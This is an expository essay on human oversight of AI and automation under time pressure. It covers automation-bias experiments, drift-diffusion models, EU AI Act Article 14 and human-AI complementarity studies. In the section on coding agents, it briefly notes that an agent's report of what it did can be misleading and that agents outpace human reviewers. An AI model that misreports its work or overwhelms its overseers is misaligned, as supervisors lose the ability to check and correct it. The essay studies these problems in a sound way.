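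These studies are small, and none compared drivers who got reminders with drivers of the same car who got none, so the reminders may have prevented even worse inattention. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, considers escalating reminders very effective at changing behaviour but worries that the new behaviour isn't always attention. Drivers should find it harder to get around a camera than a steering sensor, because they have to look up. But they could learn to glance at the road every few seconds, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. A good test would randomly assign drivers to different monitors and measure how quickly the drivers respond to unexpected hazards, rather than how often the warnings escalate.

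Regulators have gone ahead without much evidence of this kind. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that countries applying the UN rules adopted amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026. The amendments strengthen driver monitoring but also let cars start more manoeuvres by themselves, including while the driver's hands are off the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) quotes the record of an earlier meeting, at which China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the existing rules were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to fix safety problems, which doesn't answer the question. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that such cars were becoming too much like fully automated ones.

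### When a takeover is defensible

The case for letting a machine take over is strongest when it measures the danger itself, as Auto GCAS does by predicting a collision with the ground. A car's camera provides less direct evidence of danger, since most glances away from the road don't end in a crash. Autoland relied on cabin pressure and the pilots' failure to intervene, which fit an unconscious crew but also a conscious one content to let it fly. An estimate of stress is even less direct evidence of danger than these signals.

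A machine that measures danger well also needs a safe way to respond. A climb is a good default for a fighter because there is usually nothing above it. The climb could be dangerous if another aircraft is in the way, and Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. Stopping is a less safe default for a car, because a stationary car in a motorway lane may cause a crash. The UN regulation therefore requires cars that can propose lane changes to be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane before stopping on a highway, if it is safe to do so.

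Medicine often has no safe default. An AI tool that blocks prescriptions it flags as wrong could protect one patient from a harmful drug but deprive another of a necessary one. Prompting the clinician to confirm the prescription or call a colleague would be better, unless the danger is as clear-cut as a recorded allergy to the drug.

An easy override limits the harm when the machine is wrong, but only if the operator notices the error in time. A confused pilot could also use it to cancel a recovery that would have saved them. None of these systems depends on settling the harder question of whether a machine should ever refuse an override from someone it has classified as impaired. The Autoland pilots could only cancel the whole system or leave it alone, but they needed to use the radio while it flew. A more modest improvement would be to let operators take back one function at a time.

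These conditions rule out takeover for many of the most important decisions. If the Black Hawk pilot in the storm headed for a mountainside, a system like Auto GCAS could in principle pull the helicopter up, but it could not tell the pilot which valley led to safety. An AI copilot could only recommend one, and the pilot would have to judge within seconds whether to trust the recommendation.

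## Operators checking the AI under time pressure

A pilot who gets a recommended route during a storm has limited time to check it. Time pressure and bad advice can each cause mistakes. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options, gives a theoretical reason to expect them to do more harm together.

In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. On average the total moves towards the correct answer, but noise sometimes carries it to the wrong threshold first. Time pressure brings the thresholds closer together. Advice can move the starting point, so that the recommended answer needs less evidence than the other. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that ready-made AI answers shift the starting point in this way, and suggests testing this by fitting the model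 to people's decisions.

Suppose the right answer's threshold is at +*a* and the wrong answer's at −*a*, the starting point is *z*, the drift is *v* and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. The probability of reaching the right threshold first is

(1 − e^(−2*v*(*a* + *z*))) / (1 − e^(−4*va*))

The table shows the result for a drift of 0.5 when advice moves the starting point by 0.5 towards the recommended answer. These illustrative values don't come from any experiment.

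| | Unhurried (*a* = 2) | Hurried (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% right | 73% right |
| Wrong advice | 79% right | 46% right |
| Right advice | 94% right | 90% right |

Wrong advice lowers the unhurried person's accuracy by 9 percentage points and the hurried person's by 27, to below chance. The advice shifts both people the same amount toward the wrong threshold, but that shift covers a quarter of the distance for the unhurried person (*a* = 2) and half of it for the hurried person (*a* = 1).

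Correct advice also helps the hurried person more. If the AI is right 70% of the time, its advice raises average accuracy from 88% to 89% for the unhurried person and from 73% to 77% for the hurried one. With these settings, advice improves accuracy on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, wherever the thresholds are. Hurried people could therefore follow wrong advice much more often than unhurried people and still gain more from the AI. An experiment that measures only how often people follow wrong advice can't show whether hurry has made their decisions worse.

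### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants saw the same images again with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

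The researchers calculated the weight each pathologist gave the AI's advice by dividing the distance between the pathologist's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. If a pathologist first said 40%, the AI said 60% and the pathologist then said 50%, the weight would be 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017).

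Some of that rise may come from random variation rather than reliance on the AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and any change counts towards the score. A pathologist who ignored the AI and happened to move from 40% to 45% would score 0.25. If time pressure makes estimates more erratic, it will raise the score even if nobody pays more attention to the AI. In a separate regression, the AI's coefficient also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48, but Rosbach and colleagues report no test of whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

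When pathologists had the AI, the average error in their final estimates rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 percentage points under the countdown, a change that was not statistically significant. Without the AI, it rose from 13.6 to 15.3. Hurried pathologists with the AI were slightly more accurate on average than unhurried ones without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias. Some genetic tests need a sample in which at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so they looked for cases where a pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of that threshold but the pathologist then agreed with the AI on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 of them under a countdown. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points in those 19 and 19.4 in the rest, and the researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe.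 But the errors in both groups varied so widely that a difference of this size could easily be chance.

In the same count, pathologists who were first on the wrong side of the decision threshold followed the AI to the right side in only 29 cases. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good to their decisions, even though it improved the average estimate.

### The order of advice and judgment

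*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found that time pressure had a clearer effect on reliance. For 20 minutes, 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. About half saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could take longer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

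The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best scored 0.5. Overreliance is the share of puzzles in which the participant gave the AI's answer when it was not the best. Each cell shows the result without the countdown, then with it.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
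| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice was shown first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (*p* = 0.008) but barely lowered the score. The AI's answer was not the best one in 40% of puzzles, so the rise affected only about 7 puzzles in 100, and participants lost half a point on some of those. Time pressure lowered scores far more among participants without AI.

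The best time to show the advice depended on the time available. Without the countdown, scores and times were similar for the two orders. With the countdown, seeing the advice first saved 14 seconds a puzzle and earned a similar score, or about 1.1 points a minute compared with 0.8. Showing the advice first would suit someone with a long queue of routine cases. For a single decision that could kill someone, it might be worth taking the extra 14 seconds to follow bad advice less often.

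An earlier experiment in the same paper found no significant rise in overreliance. Its 159 participants each alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without the countdown and 56% with it (*p* = 0.13). Participants who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared, so their blocks without a countdown were a poor comparison. This plausibly explains the null result, and Swaroop and colleagues designed the larger experiment to avoid the problem. The lasting effect of the countdown also suggests that operators may keep taking shortcuts after an emergency is over.

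*Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a way to work out when leaning harder on an AI makes sense. Suppose the operator alone would be right with probability *p*, and the AI with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. When only the AI is right, the operator accepts its advice with probability *h*. When only the operator is right, they give in to the bad advice with probability *f*. The final decision is then right with probability

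*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*

If time pressure raises *h* and *f* by the same amount, accuracy improves whenever the AI is more accurate than the operator. Time pressure also makes the operator less accurate. In the puzzles, the countdown cut the average score without AI from 0.66 to 0.51, while the AI alone averaged 0.70, so participants who followed the AI more were behaving sensibly. A rise in *f* without a matching rise in *h* would be dangerous, because it would mean that people under time pressure had become worse at telling good advice from bad. Overreliance rates can't show this because they leave out the cases where the AI was right.

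Researchers disagree about how time pressure affects reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools, and assumed that a valid measure of reliance would be higher for those with one hour. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The order of events may explain part of the disagreement.

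*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) found that people who were first shown an AI's prediction of a student's performance were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and having less time to reconsider usually made them less likely to accept its advice. In both experiments, time pressure seems to have kept people close to whichever answer came first. Operators in a hurry may therefore rely too much on the AI if they see its answer first, and too little if they have already decided.

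### Emergency clinicians who answer before the advice arrives

In a real emergency, the designer may not control which comes first. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured patients. A recorded voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinician then had 30 seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases there was no AI. In others, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them, and in half of the cases it also gave recommendations at the end. Three-quarters of the recommendations were right.

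The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with recommendations than with no AI (95% confidence interval 21% to 170% higher). With the summary alone, they were 26% higher than with no AI (21% lower to 98% higher), which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between recommendations and the summary alone wasn't significant either, so recommendations may not be better than summaries. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how time pressure affected decisions.

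The recommendations themselves may not have produced much of the benefit. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. They changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the recommendation in only 16 decisions. Final answers that clinicians had chosen before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for answers chosen at the same stage in the other two conditions. The advice could not have informed those answers. The 64% is inflated because it excludes early mistakes that clinicians corrected after seeing the advice, but 16 corrections can explain only part of the gap. The rest may be due to chance or some other difference between the conditions.

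Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing a bad recommendation. Most had already decided before they saw the AI's advice, which protected them from its mistakes but also kept them from using its help. Showing the advice earlier would give clinicians more chance to use it, but the AI would have to base it on fewer findings.

The experiment was an anonymous online test, so it also left out the personal risk of going against the AI. A surgical resident told the researchers that in a real case, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Other participants worried that if they ignored a recommendation, colleagues would distrust them or they would face legal trouble.

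### Raising the stakes

In an emergency, people have less time and their mistakes can do more harm. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people check advice more carefully when more depends on it. In the study, 52 online participants looked for signs of a made-up bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures. They diagnosed 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was right about 28 of them. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and participants could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

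With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they made more errors when the AI was wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer a median of 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

In Johnson's low-stakes group, an extra standard deviation of time went with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the multiplier was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1, so taking longer made no difference. Johnson concludes that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but these estimates support only the milder claim that thinking longer did not help them resist it.

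Even the milder claim gives reason to doubt that a frightening situation will make operators careful. But it rests on a small experiment in which both groups rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, at or near the top of the scale, so the stakes may not have felt different to them. The effect of thinking time is also hard to isolate, because people choose to spend longer on pictures they find confusing.

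### Good and misleading advice in intensive care

Average performance across all of an AI's advice can hide how badly people do when the AI fails. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University developed a method called Joint Activity Testing to show this. It tests people and the AI together on cases chosen to include some the AI handles well, some it handles poorly and some in between.

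*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the researchers' largest test, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

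These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases on their own. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases on average. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that participants worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies.

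If every prediction were as good or as bad as these extremes, the AI would improve the average rating as long as it misled people in fewer than about 36% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average would probably buy it. But some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses handled easily without help, so the AI caused errors as well as failing to prevent them. A missed emergency can also do much more harm than an unnecessary visit to a stable patient.

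Highlighting the relevant data did not stop people from being misled by the AI's prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed any effect of the notes, even when the data in the notes didn't support it. Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong. The published accounts don't describe any time pressure, so these participants weren't being rushed. The drift-diffusion model implies that time pressure would make the problem worse, but nobody appears to have run this test under those conditions.

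### Whether a fast AI saves any time

AI will give people more time to think, as developers often promise, only if it saves more time than its output takes to check. If an assessment ordinarily takes *t*₀ minutes, and the AI takes *t*₁ minutes plus *c* minutes of extra checking, the decision-maker gains time only if *t*₀ − *t*₁ is greater than *c*.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply this reasoning to warnings of a nuclear attack. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, so leaders have little time to decide whether the attack is real and how to respond. Advocates hope that AI could identify a launch from sensor data sooner. If AI cut the time this takes from six minutes to one, leaders would gain five minutes. But if confirming the AI's warning took seven minutes longer than confirming an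 ordinary one, they would have two minutes less than before.

Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why checking a system's warning could be slow. The system's accuracy in tests doesn't show whether a particular warning is right. Such systems can also fail on inputs that a person would read correctly, so their mistakes are hard to anticipate. And it is often difficult to find out what a verdict was based on.

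Checking matters even more because real attacks are rare. If a system gave a false warning once every ten years and a real attack came once every thousand years, about 99% of its warnings would be false. Nobody could responsibly act on a warning without confirming it, however good the system's record.

This argument isn't based on measurements, and it doesn't rule out a benefit. Officers would presumably check a warning from any source, so only the checking that the AI adds counts against it. Some outputs are quick to verify. An AI that directs an analyst to the one satellite image that matters could save time even if the analyst trusts nothing else about it, but one that reports only a probability of attack leaves the analyst to start from the beginning.

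Organisations can also use the time AI saves to make more decisions. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on anonymous sources, which alleged that the Israeli military used AI to produce lists of bombing targets in Gaza. One source said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. If these accounts are accurate, the time pressure came from commanders who wanted people to keep pace with the machine, not from an external threat such as an approaching missile.

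### Supervising agents that work faster than people read

Software developers face a less deadly version of the same problem when they use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Many agents ask a person to approve certain steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can properly review them, and that people who are constantly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve.

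If an agent asks for approval 40 times an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, each hour of the agent's work needs two hours of checking. It is easier for the supervisor to check less carefully than to slow the agent down or find a colleague to help. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents already take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests, or that the agent will do what its plan describes.

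Mitchell and colleagues also expect supervisors to get worse with time. They take up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about industrial automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Their position paper draws on other people's research and on developers' own accounts. The evidence that people lose skills from using AI agents is still early, so the argument about speed is stronger than the argument about decline.

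The agent could request approval only before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. In the example, cutting 40 requests an hour to 10 would give the supervisor six minutes for each, but nobody would check the other steps as they happened. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a review of the finished work misses some kinds of error, and an agent's report of what it did can be misleading.

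### Remedies that cost time

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is the remedy with the best evidence under time pressure. In the countdown version of the alien puzzles, participants who answered first followed suboptimal advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice first (*p* = 0.04). But they were not significantly more accurate, and they took 14 seconds longer on each puzzle.

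Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice may help some more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied on the AI more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who overrelied more scored about 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Those who overrelied less gained no accuracy from answering first. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a fresh test. But participants who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, so software could use early behavior to identify who should answer first.

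The software would also need a way to identify the cases in which the operator should decide first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest using the AI's own uncertainty to pick out the hard cases. But when the AI is confident and wrong, the software would treat the case as easy and show the bad advice first. Deciding first also has the drawback that Cao and colleagues found, since a hurried operator may not have time to correct a mistake after seeing the AI's advice.

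Other remedies have less support. In the intensive-care study, explanatory notes did not offset a misleading prediction. Giving emergency clinicians a summary without a recommendation may have helped a little, but the result was too uncertain to tell. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* proposes adding deliberate friction to make people examine an answer before accepting it. If this works, the fitted starting point should move back towards the middle. Testing for that shift would be more informative than checking only whether people agree with the AI less. The paper also predicts that the wrong kind of friction will overload beginners, who will then go back to accepting the machine's answer.

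When a manager rather than an emergency sets the deadline, the obvious remedy is to give people more time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* supports this, at least for advice that people see first. Johnson's experiment suggests that extra time may not help when the stakes are high, but that result is too weak to justify rushing people.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

European law relies on human oversight as a safeguard but recognises that it can fail. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must supply each system so that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

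These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The AI Act excludes purely military systems, so Article 14 will not cover nuclear warning or the selection of bombing targets.

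Awareness is a modest requirement, because an operator can know that people tend to trust machines too much and still not know which recommendations are wrong. The emergency clinicians knew that their system could make mistakes, but this didn't help them identify the bad recommendations. The article requires more when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

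Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for checking an output, but it requires oversight measures to suit the system's "context of use", which a court could read as covering time pressure. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A company that sells software to pathologists can warn them about the bias, but their hospital decides how many images they have to read in an hour.

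## When two fallible checkers beat the better one

Pathologists checking an AI's diagnoses could do worse than the AI alone, even with unlimited time. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell 0.23 short of whichever party did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so they did not achieve complementarity.

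That average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. Three experiments by Cabrera and colleagues included an example of each, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. That judgment mattered because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

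The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, which is mostly what emergencies require. Combinations gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. The researchers could identify the better party only by its score in the same experiment, and luck inflates the higher score. This bias matters most when the two are nearly equal, so it can't explain the large losses where the AI was much better.

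Newer AI does not seem to have closed the gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23, which might have been an early sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a loss of 0.35 against the better party (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss rests on a small part of the evidence. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

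These averages may well understate what is possible, partly because most of the experiments didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that only 10 included such feedback. Where the AI explained its answers and participants got feedback, human–AI combinations beat the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30, though the credible interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else may account for the difference. If feedback is the cause, operators will benefit little from it in real emergencies, which are too rare to teach anyone when to trust the AI, but a simulator could provide the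 practice.

The other reason is that participants mostly received a finished answer and couldn't discuss it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and the stronger model, GPT-4o, was right 71% of the time, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer alone. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to experiments with one-way advice, participants got only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always siding with whoever was right. On every item the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A pilot in a storm is more likely to get one-way advice, because a conversation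 takes time.

### Adding up confidence

Two people can also do worse together than the better one would alone. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person said alone which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

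The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how sharply their answers shifted from one display to the other as the contrast difference changed. They then asked what the pair's sensitivity should be if the partners shared only their confidence.

Suppose that the true difference is *x*, and that each person perceives it with random noise whose standard deviation is 1/*s*. A person's confidence is the difference they perceive divided by their usual noise. It averages *sx* and has noise of 1. If the pair adds the two confidences, with opposite signs when they favour different displays, the total averages (*s*₁ + *s*₂)*x*. Independent noise adds up more slowly, to √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

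(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

The pair outperforms the better partner only if the weaker partner's *s*₂ is more than about 41% of the better partner's *s*₁ (the exact ratio is √2 − 1). Below that, the weaker partner adds more noise than information, because the pair gives both partners' confidence equal weight.

A pair that knew how reliable each partner was could multiply each confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. The total would then average (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)*x* with noise of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), for a sensitivity of

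√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

which is never below the better partner's.

Suppose an operator and an AI both start with a sensitivity of 1. Stress cuts the operator's sensitivity to 0.3, but the operator sounds as confident as before. Adding their confidence gives the pair a sensitivity of 1.3/√2, or about 0.92, which is worse than the AI alone. Weighting each partner's judgment by its true reliability gives √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. The table converts these sensitivities into accuracy on a case that the AI alone would get right 84% of the time.

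| Operator's sensitivity (AI = 1) | Operator alone | Pair adds confidence | Pair weights by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| 0.41 | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 82% | 85% |

Stress could do more damage than this if it makes the operator's perception noisier and the operator mistakes the noise for strong evidence, because they will then sound more confident than before. If the operator's true sensitivity is the same 0.3, the pair's sensitivity would fall to about 0.57 and its accuracy to 72%.

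Reliability weighting requires somebody to know whether the operator is impaired. In the example, giving a fit operator the low weight meant for an impaired one would cut the pair's accuracy from 92% to 89%. Giving an impaired operator full weight would cut it from 85% to 82%. Because both mistakes reduce accuracy by about three points, the low weight makes sense only if the operator is at least about 50% likely to be impaired. An alarm from the hypothetical stress detector raised that probability to only 11%.

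One of Bahrami and colleagues' experiments comes close to this situation. On randomly chosen trials, they added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither. When both partners saw equally clear displays, the pair beat its better member. When only one partner's display was noisy, the pair gained no reliable advantage, and most pairs in which one member had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than their better member. Nobody had told the partners about the noise, just as a stressed operator may not realise that their judgment has slipped. But stress differs from visual noise in that a frightened person may well notice their fear and speak less confidently.

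In two further experiments, the researchers removed parts of the exchange. Pairs who could share only their answers, not how sure they were, no longer beat their better member, but pairs who could talk without ever learning the right answer still did. An AI that gives only a recommendation resembles the first case. The success without feedback may not carry over to machines, because people have spent their lives reading one another's hesitation but have no practice at reading confidence from a percentage on a screen.

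Partners can share confidence quickly. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019) repeated the experiment with partners who couldn't speak but held linked handles, so each could feel how hard the other pushed. More confident people tended to move earlier and push harder. Pairs with similar sensitivity again beat their better member, and pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 again did worse than theirs. The linked pairs decided in about 3 seconds, compared with 14 for pairs who talked. An AI could push on a control stick in the same way, gently when unsure and firmly when confident. However, these pairs were not under time pressure, and the handle would transmit an impaired operator's misplaced confidence just as fast.

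### Counting whose answer prevails

Adding up confidence is only one way to settle a disagreement. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out what must be true for a pair to achieve complementarity on yes-or-no decisions, however the pair reaches them. They derived this condition by counting cases in which the person answers, the AI answers and the pair then makes a final decision.

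| What happened | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They disagreed and the human's answer prevailed | *H*₊ | *H*₋ |
| They disagreed and the machine's answer prevailed | *M*₊ | *M*₋ |
| They agreed but the final decision was the opposite | *S*₊ | *S*₋ |

Human correction means that *H*₊ is greater than *H*₋, so when the human's answer prevails over the AI's, it is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic correction means the same for the AI, with *M*₊ greater than *M*₋.

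To compare the pair with the AI alone, ignore every case where they give the same answer. In the cases that remain, either the human's answer prevailed or the pair dropped a shared answer. The pair gains *H*₊ + *S*₊ right decisions in those cases and loses *H*₋ + *S*₋. The comparison with the human works the same way. The pair therefore beats both only if

*H*₊ − *H*₋ > *S*₋ − *S*₊ and *M*₊ − *M*₋ > *S*₋ − *S*₊

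If the pair never departs from an answer the human and the AI share, *S*₊ and *S*₋ are zero, and these inequalities become human correction and algorithmic correction. The pair then gets more cases right than either party would alone exactly when both conditions hold. Without human correction it does no better than the AI, and without algorithmic correction it does no better than the human.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The clinician-AI pairs had very different results in two of the studies.

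| | Knee scans | Colorectal videos |
|---|---|---|
| Human's answer prevailed, rightly / wrongly | 202 / 238 | 954 / 251 |
| AI's answer prevailed, rightly / wrongly | 46 / 21 | 827 / 540 |
| Shared answer dropped, rightly / wrongly | 1 / 11 | 245 / 173 |
| Human alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Final decision | 77% | 80% |

In the knee study, human correction failed because the radiologists' wrong answers prevailed over the AI's 36 more times than their right ones did. Dropping answers that the radiologists and the AI had agreed on lost another 10 correct readings. In total, the pair got 46 fewer of the 1,548 readings right than the AI alone, a loss of 3 percentage points. In the colorectal study, both conditions held comfortably. Of 10,580 readings, the pair got 775 more right than the AI alone and 359 more than the endoscopists alone.

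Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the pair failed to beat it because clinicians overruled it too often. In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and when only the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the failure in these four studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts point to underreliance instead, since clinicians in all four studies gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in about 15% of cases or fewer.

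The counts also help explain the split in the 2024 meta-analysis. Suppose an operator is equally likely to keep an answer whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is more accurate overall, cases where only the AI is right will outnumber cases where only the operator is. The operator's answer will then prevail more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and human correction will fail. If the operator is more accurate, algorithmic correction will fail instead. Either way, the pair's accuracy will be between the operator's and the AI's. For the pair to beat a more accurate AI, the operator has to be more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones.

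Whether the pair beats the AI alone depends on the share of right answers the operator keeps divided by the share of wrong ones. This ratio must exceed the number of cases where only the AI is right divided by the number where only the operator is. For the knee scans, that threshold was 284 divided by 223, or 1.27. The radiologists kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08, which was too low. The endoscopists kept 64% and 23%, a ratio of 2.7. They gave in to bad advice far more often than the radiologists did, but were much better at telling good advice from bad.

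Some of the endoscopists' gain may have come from looking at the case again. In 418 decisions, they changed an answer that the AI agreed with. The AI's advice can hardly have caused these changes, which were right more often than wrong. They account for 72 of the 359 extra right decisions, but a second look could also have helped in cases where the AI disagreed. A fair test would have another group look at the cases again without any advice.

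### Mistakes on the same cases

When both parties make the same mistake, neither can correct it unless the pair happens to drop the shared answer. Settling disagreements can therefore raise the pair's accuracy to at most 100% minus the share of cases that both get wrong. That maximum was 95% for the knee scans and 87% for the colorectal videos.

If the human is wrong with probability *e*₁, the AI with probability *e*₂ and both with probability *b*, their error correlation is

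(*b* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

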